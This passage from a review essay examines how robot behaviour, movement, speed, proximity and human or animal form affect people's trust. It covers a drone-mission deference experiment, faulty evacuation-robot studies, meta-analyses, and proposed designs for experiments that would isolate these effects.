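People may have given way without trusting the robot much, because they trusted their own eyes even less. Those who gave way had been 49% confident in their first answer, compared with 66% for those who held firm. But the link with perceived intelligence suggests that trust in the robot's ability also mattered.

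The second experiment, conducted online with 423 participants, compared the animated humanoid with two versions of a plain machine with a camera. One version reacted to people's choices in the same words as the humanoid. The other explained the task aloud at the start but then displayed only "enemy" or "ally" in a text box.

| Virtual robot | Identifications changed after it disagreed |
|---|---|
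| Humanoid that reacted to choices | 67.9% |
| Plain machine that reacted to choices | 68.9% |
| Plain machine with a text box | 65.1% |

The humanoid influenced identifications significantly more than the machine with the text box, but only by about three percentage points. For missile decisions, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The plain machine that talked influenced people at least as much as the humanoid did, so conversation probably explains the humanoid's small advantage better than its human shape does. People who kept their own judgment when the humanoid disagreed lost more confidence than those who did so with the text box, but people who changed their judgment to match the text box gained more confidence than those who changed it to match the humanoid.

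The text box result is the most interesting one for comparing robots with other automation. During the mission, the text box worked like a decision aid, and people still deferred to it in about two-thirds of cases. On a hard visual task with no feedback, people apparently didn't need a machine to have a body in the room, or a human-like one on the screen, to defer to it.

### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

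A series of staged evacuations seems to show the opposite. In simulations, people largely abandoned a robot that had guided them badly, but in a real building they followed it.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. After bad guidance in the first maze, reported trust fell by 53%. Trust and the decision to use the robot were strongly correlated (0.745).

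A later simulation was closer to a real evacuation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had a robot lead people through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour around another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and a countdown gave participants 30 seconds to get out. They were told they would not survive if they were too slow. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked one about as far away. Among the 56 people the robot had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 it had taken on the detour.

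The same group then staged the events in a real building and described the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers were mostly college students who did not know the purpose of the research. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led some people straight to a conference room and others into the wrong room first, where it circled twice. While the volunteers sat reading in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

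| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Real building | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Thirteen people is a small group, but chance is very unlikely to explain the contrast. If all 13 follow, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 75%, three times the rate in the simulation.

The researchers tested other failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For six others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Gizmodo Australia reports that two of those six squeezed into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. Across all versions, Wagner and colleagues found that 27 of the 29 people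 who had seen the robot fail still followed or stayed with it.

### Presence, danger or no other way out

The robot's record changed the share of people who followed it by 47 percentage points in the simulation but made no difference in the building. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people ignore a robot's past performance once it is standing in front of them. The researchers suggested that people may have come to see the robot as an authority figure, which would fit Deng and colleagues' finding about roles.

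But the building differed from the simulation in more than the robot's presence, since it also had real smoke, no countdown, a different group of participants, and experimenters close by. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations the researchers raised, including that students followed the robot out of politeness or thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Nobody was shown the robot on a screen in the same smoky hallway, so the effect of presence can't be isolated.

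People can also overlook a robot's bad record when they see it only on a screen. In the office simulation, other participants saw a speech bubble in which the robot apologised for the detour, promised to guide them better this time or said that its exit was closer. When shown during the emergency, each message restored following to about the level seen with a robot that had made no detour. An apology or promise straight after the detour had no significant effect, and neither did an empty bubble during the emergency.

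How much danger people felt may explain part of the contrast. In the virtual mazes, some participants could lose a bonus of up to one dollar, and others could lose their character's life. After bad guidance, the number choosing the robot fell by 30% with the bonus and by 50% with the simulated threat to life. People who took the danger more seriously were thus more likely to abandon a bad guide. In the real building, several participants told the researchers that they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel they were in immediate danger. If so, they saw no risk in following the robot, and their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would trust it with their lives.

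Wagner and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, that stress makes people passive and ready to accept any instruction. The two explanations can't both be true of the same person at the same moment. Participants' accounts support the first explanation, though people may play down their fear afterwards. Measuring heart rate or another sign of stress during the evacuation would help decide between them.

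The alternatives people saw are probably at least as important. In the office simulation, the sign to the other exit was in plain view, and of the 149 people in all conditions who did not follow the robot, 126 took that exit. In the real building, many said they had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. They knew the way they had come in, but there was smoke in that hallway, so going back may have looked more dangerous. Similarly, some people in the maze with the bonus kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought any guide was better than none. Wagner and colleagues hold that a decision involves trust only if people realise they could choose otherwise, and they concede that the evacuation may not meet this condition.

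People in the building may also have judged the bad guidance less harshly. In the simulation, only 36% of those who took the detour said that the robot had done a good job. In the building, most people noticed the mistake, but Lewis and colleagues report that participants did not generally rate the robot as a bad guide, and that even those who did still followed it. If people excused the mistake, they had no reason to hold it against the robot later. Their answers afterwards don't establish whether they trusted the robot either, because 81% said that following it showed that they trusted it, and so may have inferred their trust from having followed it.

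None of the evacuations included another kind of automated guide. An illuminated arrow on the wall could have pointed to the wrong room first and then, once the smoke appeared, to the back exit. If people followed the arrow as readily as the robot, their behaviour would reflect how they treat any directions in a fire. If they followed the robot but ignored the arrow, the robot's body would have made them overlook errors that they hold against another machine.

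## Testing movement

Another difference is that the evacuation robot drives ahead, while an illuminated arrow would stay on the wall. Movement was the first feature that Hancock and colleagues named in 2011, but the word "mobile" covers several abilities. A factory arm on a fixed base has moving parts, a tram travels through space it shares with people, and a robot vacuum cleaner also chooses its own path. If one of these abilities affects trust, the others may not.

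Path choice is hard to test because people can't see it directly. Two warehouse carts that take the same curve look identical, even if one planned its route and the other is replaying a recording. People can only infer a choice from what they know about the cart or from seeing it react to an obstacle.

### Danger and apparent life

Movement could lower trust because a moving machine can hurt someone. Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *In Sync*, noticed this while building a flexible, one-metre rod for another purpose. The rod stood on a pedestal and bent in different directions. In pilot tests, people found a version with a steel spring core heavy and dangerous, and some worried that it would hit them. They found a later version with a thin fibreglass core light and unthreatening. These were informal impressions, but they suggest that people respond to what a collision with a machine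 would do to them, and not only to its movement.

Movement can also make a machine seem alive. *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy, likability* (Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016) reviews the psychology behind this. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of three moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as having goals and mental states. Later researchers found that an object tends to look alive when it changes speed or direction without an outside cause. Shapes that move at random can seem to be chasing a target if they keep their fronts turned towards it.

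People also read purpose into the paths of real robots. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), one participant described a robot as a bit slow and said it sometimes moved in a way that "wasn't completing the mission". The robots in the experiment had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

These two mechanisms affect the 2011 claim differently. If movement matters only because it is dangerous, people should be equally wary of a forklift, and robots need no separate explanation. Apparent life could affect trust in a new way, because a person who sees a machine as having goals may wonder whether those goals are good. This could raise or lower trust. If it raises trust, it could cancel out the effect of danger, so an experiment that found no overall effect of movement would not rule out either mechanism.

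### Faster and closer

Most experiments on movement vary how fast a robot goes or how near it comes. Macarthur, Stowers and Hancock (2017), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, had a mobile robot approach people at different speeds and distances. People trusted the robot less when it came closer or moved faster. Distance had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and accounted for about 9% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained. Speed accounted for about 4%. Macarthur and colleagues call that effect significant too, although its p-value of 0.059 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

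*Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* (Story, Webb and colleagues, 2022) found no such effects with a real robot arm. Eighty-three people each completed a simplified aircraft assembly task six times. The arm brought pipes to foam blocks, and the participant fitted connectors to them. It moved at 150, 200 or 250 millimetres per second and swerved if it came within a set distance, either 0.2 or 0.3 metres, of the person's head or hands. Average trust stayed between 42.0 and 43.3 in all six conditions, near the top of the scale. Neither speed (p = 0.078) nor distance (p = 0.195) had a significant effect on trust, although people found the work more demanding at the highest speed.

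The result for distance is weak evidence because participants could move freely. On average they stayed more than 0.7 metres from the arm in every condition, and the arm's position differed by only about 3 centimetres between the two settings. The result for speed is more informative, but safety guidelines limited the arm to 250 millimetres per second, and one participant asked why protective equipment was necessary. If people felt safe at every speed, the danger explanation also predicts no change in trust.

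A virtual robot can go faster without putting anyone at risk. *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, February 2026) describes an experiment in which 56 people loaded boxes onto a robot in a projected warehouse. The robot travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second, along a straight aisle or around the end of a shelf. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 18 trials.

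Trust averaged 93.2 on the straight path and 91.3 on the curved one. Speed made no difference on the straight path, but on the curved path people trusted the robot most at the middle speed. They said it seemed less reliable and consistent when it went too slowly or too fast. Haney and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that predictability may matter more than speed, and these results fit that research better than they fit the idea that faster robots are more frightening.

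The experiment can't separate the effects of predictability and visibility, because people could see the robot better on the straight path. "Predictable" was also one of the ten items in the trust questionnaire, so a less predictable robot would score lower even if people's trust was otherwise unchanged. The differences were small, and with averages above 90, trust had little room to rise. Haney and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew the virtual robot could not hurt them. The 2015 conference poster *Establishing Trust in Human-Robot Interaction The Significance of Social and Personal Distance* has the same limitation. Its participants watched videos in which a robot stayed within or beyond touching distance of their avatar, and distance had no significant effect on trust.

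The experiments are compatible with the danger explanation, because the clearest effect came from a robot that approached people, and the weakest results came from a slow arm and from robots that could not touch anyone. But the experiments used different robots, tasks and questionnaires, and none varied danger while keeping the movement the same, so the pattern could have other causes.

### Smooth, jerky and synchronised movement

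Experiments that vary how a robot moves come closer to testing the effect of seeming alive. Castro-González and colleagues had people play ten games of noughts and crosses against Baxter, a large industrial robot on a fixed stand. For some participants, the robot's arm moved smoothly in shallow arcs. For others, it made a series of short movements at right angles to one another. Half the participants saw only one arm because a curtain hid the rest of the robot, while the others also saw its head, torso and second arm. The main analysis covers 34 people.

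| Rating | Smooth | Mechanical | Effect of movement style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 4.88 | 3.73 | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Seeming alive | 3.55 | 2.76 | Borderline (p = 0.055) |
| Unpleasantness | 2.20 | 1.61 | Borderline (p = 0.063) |
| Trustworthiness | Not given here | Not given here | Not significant |

Smooth movement made the robot seem more alive and more unpleasant only when people could see its whole body. It made people like the robot more whether or not a curtain blocked part of their view. So a robot's movement can change how much people like it and how alive it seems without a detectable change in trust.

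However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust. With about 17 people for each style of movement, it was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, about *d* = 1. The robot also cheated once against everyone in the main analysis, by placing a piece on top of the participant's. Castro-González and colleagues added the cheating to make the robot seem more alive, but it strongly affected trust. Among people who saw one mechanical arm, trustworthiness averaged 2.32 out of 7 when it cheated and 4.50 when it played fairly. Anger at the cheating may have hidden any effect of the arm's movement. The smooth movements were also quicker and more direct, so people may have liked that version because they spent less time waiting.

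Bartkowski and colleagues used their flexible rod to test another property of movement, synchrony. A sensor on each participant's back tracked how they leaned, and the rod could bend in time with them. The researchers compared this with simple and random movement in an experiment with 51 people. They called the machine an "installation" and made it look unlike a person, an animal or a familiar robot. Synchronised movement raised scores on a questionnaire about trust in automation, but people did not stake more money on the machine in a trust game.

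The questionnaire result is the best evidence here that movement can affect trust without a change in danger, because every group met the same light rod. But people may have trusted the rod because it bent when they did, which made it easy to predict and partly under their control, so the result doesn't establish that it seemed alive. It is still unclear from the trust game whether the higher ratings would affect what people do, though participants may have seen no point in giving money to a rod, as with other machines.

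People's trust in a travelling robot may also depend on whether it moves in step with them. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) tracked teams of one person and two robots and found that synchronised movement at close range was correlated with changes in trust. But they had manipulated trust by making the robots temporarily unresponsive. A robot that stops responding probably also falls out of step with its partner, so the failure could have caused the changes in both synchrony and trust.

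### What people stand to lose

If danger lowers trust, pooling studies by the kind of harm involved might reveal the effect. McKenna and colleagues sorted 21 studies, published between 2011 and 2020, by what made participants vulnerable. The table shows effects as a variant of *d*, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Source of vulnerability | Effects pooled | Average effect on trust | Approximate interval |
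|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 15 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 7 | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Risking money in a game | 10 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| Being near a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 | −0.44 to 0.70 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that the risk of physical harm from large robots makes it hard for trust to develop. The four categories in the table did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), although the effect is smallest in the last row, which seems to support their conclusion.

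More importantly, each figure pools the effects of whatever the experimenters varied, such as a robot's voice, gaze or reputation, so it doesn't measure the effect of vulnerability. The experiments in the last row varied things like a robot's steering software and whether it carried food, and none compared a dangerous robot with a safe one. If changing the software or the cargo made little difference to people's trust, the average effect could be 0.13 even if they intensely distrusted every heavy robot.

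The average in the last row also depends on which results it includes. McKenna and colleagues excluded two effects of −0.59 and −0.99 as outliers, both from an experiment on who was controlling a household robot. With them, the plain average for heavy robots would be about −0.27. Only one effect in that row clearly concerns movement. It comes from a study in which 26 people worked with two versions of a robot's navigation software, and at 0.12 it is too small for a study of that size to distinguish from chance.

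### Moving against standing still

All the robots in these experiments moved, so the results show at most which kinds of movement people prefer. Testing whether movement itself affects trust requires a comparison with a machine that stays still. No experiment found so far compares trust in a travelling robot with trust in the same robot standing still, or in a fixed kiosk, doing the same task.

Some experiments come close to testing whether movement affects trust. Story and colleagues describe one by Walters and colleagues in which 60% of people walked to within 0.45 metres of a stationary robot, but only 38% let it approach to about half a metre. People may therefore be more comfortable when they control the distance, although other studies did not confirm this, and comfort is not the same as trust. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025) compared a moving vehicle with the same vehicle at a standstill, while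 people inside used touch, gaze and hand gestures to select things. Trust in automation averaged 3.98 in motion and 4.35 at a standstill, a gap of about *d* = 0.5. But jolting makes it harder to point accurately, so people may have trusted the system less because it worked less well for them.

*Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, by Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reports the closest comparison. Eight people spent nine sessions over about six weeks with two robots of the same model in a house near the University of Hertfordshire. Both robots could turn their heads, play sounds, light up and show messages on a touchscreen, but only one could drive around. People felt closer to the mobile robot and liked it more (4.38 out of 5, against 3.93 for the other). On average, they rated the two robots equally safe and almost equally intelligent.

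Syrdal and colleagues did not measure trust. If trust follows liking, people would have trusted the mobile robot more, but if it follows perceived ability and safety, they would have trusted both robots about equally. The robots' tasks also differed, since the mobile one could carry things and follow people, while only the stationary one could make video calls. Participants said that being followed gave them a sense of shared experience, though they saw no practical benefit in it. This suggests that movement has a social effect, but the study had only eight participants, so a larger experiment would need to test it.

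An experiment on movement could use one robot that advises people on a task such as judging the weight of parcels. In one version, the robot drives a short loop between parcels and returns to the same spot to give its answer. In the other, its wheels stay locked and it waits for the same length of time before answering. Its answers, errors and voice are identical in both versions. Participants need to know that both versions get their information from the same fixed camera, or they may think the moving robot has seen the parcels better.

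To separate the effect of danger from that of apparent life, half the participants in each group would sit behind a strong, clear screen that the robot can't cross. The stationary robot's group needs screens too, in case people trust any machine less from behind one. The invented scores below show the effect of each mechanism if everyone trusted the stationary robot at 70 out of 100, danger lowered trust by 10 points and apparent life raised it by 10.

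| Robot | Only danger matters | Only apparent life matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, no screen | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stationary, screen | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Moving, no screen | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Moving, screen | 70 | 80 | 80 |

In the last column, an experimenter who tested only the robots without a screen would find no effect of movement, even though both mechanisms were at work. With a screen, the danger would be gone, and the experimenter would see the benefit of the robot seeming alive.

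Researchers could also use the same robot to test whether path choice affects trust. It would drive an identical recorded loop for every participant, but the researchers would tell half that it was following a fixed route and half that it was choosing its own. If only the second description changed trust, the cause would be the robot's supposed autonomy, not its movement.

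## Testing human and animal form

Researchers can test a robot's shape more easily than its movement, because they can change how a machine looks without changing what it does. A delivery cart can carry the same boxes at the same speed with or without a plastic head. But human form doesn't distinguish robots from other machines very well, because many apps and websites also have a face, a first name or a human voice. If a face raises trust in a robot and in a phone app by the same amount, the increase is due to the face rather than to the machine being a robot.

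Human form could still create a total difference, if it is more common among robots. Suppose a face adds 10 points out of 100 to trust in any machine, and that eight robots in ten have a face but only two decision aids in ten do. People would then trust the average robot 6 points more than the average aid, though they would trust a robot and an aid equally if both had faces. A remaining difference requires a face to change trust by a different amount on a robot:

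effect specific to robots = (robot with face − robot without) − (aid with face − aid without)

Most experimenters have measured only one of the two brackets.

### How looks could affect trust

People apply social habits to machines that seem social. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, describe earlier research in which people were polite to computers and preferred working with those they saw as teammates. A human-like body might strengthen these habits. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, reasoned that people would also assume a human-like robot knows roughly what a person knows, and so feel surer of what to expect from it.

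Very human-like looks might lower trust instead. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and people find them eerie. This drop in liking is called the "uncanny valley". People may also trust a plain box more at first, since Xu and colleagues note that people may take a machine-like appearance as a sign of objectivity and reliability.

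A face can also mislead people about what a machine can do. Eyes suggest that a robot can see, and a mouth suggests that it can understand speech, but a designer can paint both on a robot that can do neither. If someone steps in front of a cart because its painted eyes seem to be looking at her, her trust is badly calibrated, even if she trusts the cart about the right amount overall.

### One robot in two coverings

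To test the effect of a robot's looks alone, an experimenter has to keep its name, voice and behaviour the same. Hinds and colleagues did this well in an experiment where 292 students collected parts from drawers with a partner called Chip, who knew where the parts were and carried the bins. Chip was either a man or a remote-controlled robot in one of two coverings. One had a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the other was an angular metal shell. The man who played the human partner also steered the robot and spoke for it, following the same script each time.

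The task included five planned problems, such as a shortage of parts in the right colour. The researchers used video recordings to score how far participants relied on Chip during these problems. Reliance averaged 4.60 out of 5 with the human-like robot and 4.42 with the machine-like one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The effect was about *d* = 0.2, and the data are compatible with values from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. Both averages were close to the maximum, which left little room for the robot's looks to raise reliance.

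Participants felt slightly more responsible for the task when they worked with the machine-like robot. That could mean they trusted it less, but people also leave work to partners they don't trust, for instance because they are bored.

Before the experiment, Hinds and colleagues took both versions to a public plaza and asked 94 people how human-like they were. The version in the denim shirt scored 3.69 out of 7, and the metal one scored 2.90. Both scores were below the midpoint, so the experiment compared a machine-like robot with a somewhat less machine-like one.

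Ratings of how human-like a robot seems depend on what people have to compare it with. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) tested an on-screen adviser with either a humanoid robot's face or a camera lens. People who saw only one version rated the face no more human-like than the lens (1.46 against 1.56). Another 17 people rated both pictures and scored the face far higher (16.1 against 9.94, with the same questions scored differently). Trust ratings may have the same weakness when people see only one machine.

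The adviser's voice affected the first group's ratings much more than its picture did. Adding rises and falls to a flat voice, even random ones, increased its human-likeness rating from 0.93 to 1.65.

Using the same voice for both versions can still favor one of them. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a computer character more when its face and voice matched, so a human voice may suit a robot with a face but sound odd coming from a metal box. The remedy is to test every form with every voice, as the holiday-planning experiment with the humanoid and the smart speaker did.

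### Pooled studies of human-like design

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized benefit overall, but most of the studies examined how people perceive a robot, so the average does not estimate the effect on trust. They found no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The effect also depended on the robot's purpose and was consistently positive only for social robots. This matters when comparing robots with autopilots or alarms, because the robots most like those systems do industrial work.

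Xu and colleagues looked specifically at trust, pooling 44 effects from 4,147 people and separating a robot's appearance from its other social features. Researchers had reported some results only as "non-significant". Where the table gives a range, the lower figure counts these results as zero and the higher figure leaves them out.

| Feature | Effects | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as a human-like shape | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
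| Voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Facial expressions and gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement, such as gestures | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 |

Appearance had the smallest effect, equivalent to a *d* a little over 0.2, and its confidence interval included zero. What a robot does with its face seems to matter more than whether it looks human, although the categories are rough. The language category, for example, includes a comparison between a robot that made errors and one that didn't, which is a difference in performance rather than language.

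The pool also includes chatbots, voice assistants and characters on screens, so it is a poor measure of how social features affect trust in robots. But it allows a rough check of whether those features matter more when a robot is in the room. Xu and colleagues found that physical presence increased the correlation between social features and trust by about 0.26 (p = 0.013), more than the average correlation.

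This is the most direct evidence that form might affect trust in robots differently, but it is weak. The analysis tested seven possible influences on at most 44 effects, and it combined all the social features. The studies with physical robots probably also differed from the others in their tasks and participants. The effects of appearance alone varied between studies hardly more than expected by chance (*I*² was at most 2%), which gives no sign that appearance mattered more on physical robots than on screens. But with only 13 mostly small studies, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

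Neither meta-analysis settles whether trust drops when robots look almost human. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) tested Mori's proposal on 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated how human-like and how likeable various robots were. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale, without dropping. But the studies included almost no robots in the range where Mori predicted a drop. Average human-likeness was seldom above 3.5 out of 5, and a third of the ratings were of NAO, a small plastic humanoid that is clearly a robot.

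Mara and colleagues also measured liking rather than trust. Abu-raddaha and colleagues, however, cite a study in which many people found highly human-like robots unsettling and trusted them less than robots that looked more mechanical. Even if that result holds up, it may not be specific to robots, because a realistic face on a screen can unsettle people too.

### A driver that doesn't drive

Industrial machines are a useful test because a face rarely helps them do their work. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022) seated a NAO humanoid robot on a driverless forklift as a mock driver. Participants walked down a corridor two metres wide and passed the vehicle three times as it came towards them at 0.6 metres per second. Nineteen people met the vehicle with the mock driver and 14 met it without.

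Trust averaged 59.7 with the driver and 52.5 without it. The abstract calls the increase significant, but the reported p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The published figures imply an effect of about *d* = 0.7, with a range from roughly zero to 1.4. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 13 of the 19 people who met the driver and 5 of the 14 in the other group.

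The driver's head movement is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. When a person came within about two metres, its head turned to follow them until they had passed. Pedestrians who see this may reasonably conclude that the vehicle has noticed them and won't run them over. A rotating lamp that pointed at them might raise trust just as much. To separate the effect of the driver's form from that of its head movement, the experiment needed a group that met a NAO with a motionless head, and preferably another that met the lamp.

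Schreiter and colleagues warn that raising trust through appearance alone could be dangerous, for example if the vehicle fails to brake. If the mock driver's head kept turning while the brakes were faulty, it would reassure people who were in danger.

Two earlier experiments with industrial robot arms found no effect of lifelike features on trust. Terzioğlu and colleagues put sunglasses on an arm and gave it gaze and breathing-like movements. People found it more sociable and likeable but did not trust it more. Onnasch and Hildebrandt attached a screen with a face to an arm. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that their result differed because the earlier tasks involved handing over or manipulating objects, and people could not assume the robot would succeed. If so, a robot's appearance may affect trust mainly when people have little other information about the robot.

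### Looks or information

Carter and colleagues go further and argue that human-like features improve calibration only if they help people predict when a machine will fail. In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), people compare how they expect a machine to perform with what it does. Accurate expectations build trust and surprises reduce it. A face might raise trust at first, because people assume that a human-like machine has human-like abilities, but the effect should fade as they learn what the machine can do. Carter and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices trusted robots more if the robots had human-like head movements, until they understood the robots better.

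They tested the model with the on-screen adviser, called SAM. Students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and identified 96 ships by type and heading. SAM advised them on each ship, and they received feedback after each one. SAM was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, which made it right half the time. Some students heard a flat voice, and others heard one that rose and fell at random. The rest heard a voice that rose on whichever part of the answer was wrong, the way a person sounds when unsure. The analysis covers 93 students.

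The middle column below measures how well students accepted SAM's right answers and rejected its wrong ones, where zero means no better than chance.

| Version of SAM | Trust questionnaire | Telling right advice from wrong | Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 | 5.17 |
| Humanoid face | 4.93 | 3.06 | 5.36 |
| Flat voice | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random rises and falls | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
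| Voice rises on errors | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The face had no detectable effect on any of these. The questionnaire data were about four times as likely if appearance made no difference as if it did. But with about 46 people per picture, the experiment could not rule out an effect of 0.2 or 0.3, about the size Xu and colleagues found for appearance.

The informative voice clearly helped people decide when to rely on SAM. Its effect on questionnaire scores is less certain. Scores were higher than with the flat voice, but there was negligible evidence that they were higher than with the random voice. The abstract nevertheless describes the informative voice as decisively better than both.

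The experiment supports the claim that information matters more than looks, but it doesn't show that a human-like voice is a good way to give the information. SAM's voice rose with every error and at no other time, and the students had practised recognising the signal beforehand. A red light that came on with every error would presumably have worked as well. HATEM itself predicts that people benefit from warnings of likely errors in any medium. Carter and colleagues argue that human-like signals are more natural to interpret. To test that, they would have to compare the voice with the light without training people on either.

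SAM is a decision aid, so these results concern automation in general. If the model also holds for robots, a robot's body changes how well people's trust matches its reliability only when the body communicates something useful. A robot that turns its head before it changes direction helps people predict what it will do, as an indicator light would. The drone mission fits this view, because neither the animated humanoid nor the plain machine gave any clue about when it was wrong, and the humanoid influenced people hardly more than the plain machine did.

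### A doctor's photograph on a phone

A picture can nevertheless change trust in a decision aid. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) asked 30 younger and 30 older adults without diabetes to answer 30 questions about managing the disease. They had help from a simulated phone app that was right two-thirds of the time. The app gave everyone the same advice, but half of each age group saw a picture of gears beside it, and the other half saw a photograph of a smiling young doctor.

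Among younger adults, trust averaged 5.40 out of 7 with the doctor and 4.46 with the gears. Older adults trusted the two versions about equally. The table shows these results alongside those for SAM and the forklift, with effect sizes and approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published averages and their spread.

| Machine | What changed | People | Effect on rated trust (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
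| Phone app, younger adults | Doctor instead of gears | 30 | 0.90 (0.15 to 1.65) |
| Phone app, older adults | Doctor instead of gears | 30 | −0.09 (−0.81 to 0.62) |
| SAM | Humanoid face instead of lens | 93 | 0.00 (−0.41 to 0.41) |
| Driverless forklift | Humanoid driver added | 33 | 0.72 (0.0 to 1.4) |

Averaged over both age groups, the doctor's photograph had an effect of about 0.45. Subtracting that from the forklift's 0.72 gives an estimate of 0.27 for the effect specific to robots. The interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.15, so human form could matter much more on a robot than on an aid, or much less. The two experiments also used different questionnaires and changed different things, so even a precise figure would be hard to interpret.

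The results for behavior point the other way. Pak and colleagues scored whether participants accepted the app's advice, and whether they first took a 30-second penalty to see the alternatives. Both age groups relied more on the app with the doctor, with an effect of about *d* = 0.8. The human-like covering on Chip changed reliance by only about *d* = 0.2. Chance could just about explain the gap between these effects, and Chip's scores had less room to rise, but these results give no sign that appearance affects reliance more when the machine is a robot.

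The photograph may also have worked because the doctor suggested medical expertise, which gears don't. Testing a photograph of a smiling bus driver, or of a stethoscope alone, would help show whether the human face or the expertise made the difference.

Pooled results for screens are closer to those in Xu and colleagues' mixed pool than the single experiments would suggest. Pak and colleagues report that in 2007 Yee and colleagues combined 25 studies of human-like faces on computer interfaces and found a correlation of 0.16 with people's subjective ratings. In the mixed pool, the correlation between appearance and trust was 0.10 to 0.12. Both effects are small, though Yee and colleagues' ratings covered more than trust.

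An experiment could measure both brackets of the formula by presenting the same adviser in four forms: a robot with a face, the same robot with a blank panel, a tablet with the face, and a tablet with the panel. The voice, advice and errors would be the same in all four. The face would stay still so that it gave no extra information.

### Animal form

Researchers have studied animal form much less than human form, and little of the evidence concerns trust. An animal-like body could create different expectations from a humanlike one. For example, people might trust a dog-shaped robot to follow them home or guard a door, but not to give financial advice.

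The most suggestive result comes from a 1996 experiment with computer characters, described by Hinds and colleagues. Parise and colleagues found that people liked dog-like characters more than human-like ones but cooperated less with the dog-like ones. They thought that people felt more similar to the human-like characters. The experiment can't show how people would treat a robot dog, because the characters had no bodies and cooperation is closer to reliance than to trust. But it does show why researchers shouldn't infer trust in animal-like machines from how much people like them.

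Xu and colleagues include one comparison of human-like and animal-like robots, a study of 35 participants by Barco and colleagues. The human-like robot gave people a much stronger sense of being with a social actor, which is a finding about social presence, not trust. Other experiments in Xu and colleagues' pool used AIBO, a robot dog, and Pleo, a robot dinosaur, but didn't test the effect of the animal shape. One compared a Pleo with warm skin to one with cool skin.

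Animal form is also hard to separate from movement. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, is shaped roughly like a dog and walks like one, and people might react to the walk even if its body were a plain box. Researchers could test the shape alone by having Spot stand still while raising alarms, with a dog's head and fur for some participants and a plain shell for others. Adding a cartoon dog and a plain icon that raise the same alarms on a screen would show whether looking like a dog matters more on a robot than on a screen.

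### Humanoids in homes and workplaces

These questions have become more practical. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the Chinese firm Unitree was shipping humanoids to consumers and that Figure AI's humanoids were working on BMW assembly lines. But experiments on trust in humanoids still tend to compare whole products, as Biswas and Murray did with Pepper and Alexa in 2025, so they can't isolate the effect of the humanoid shape.

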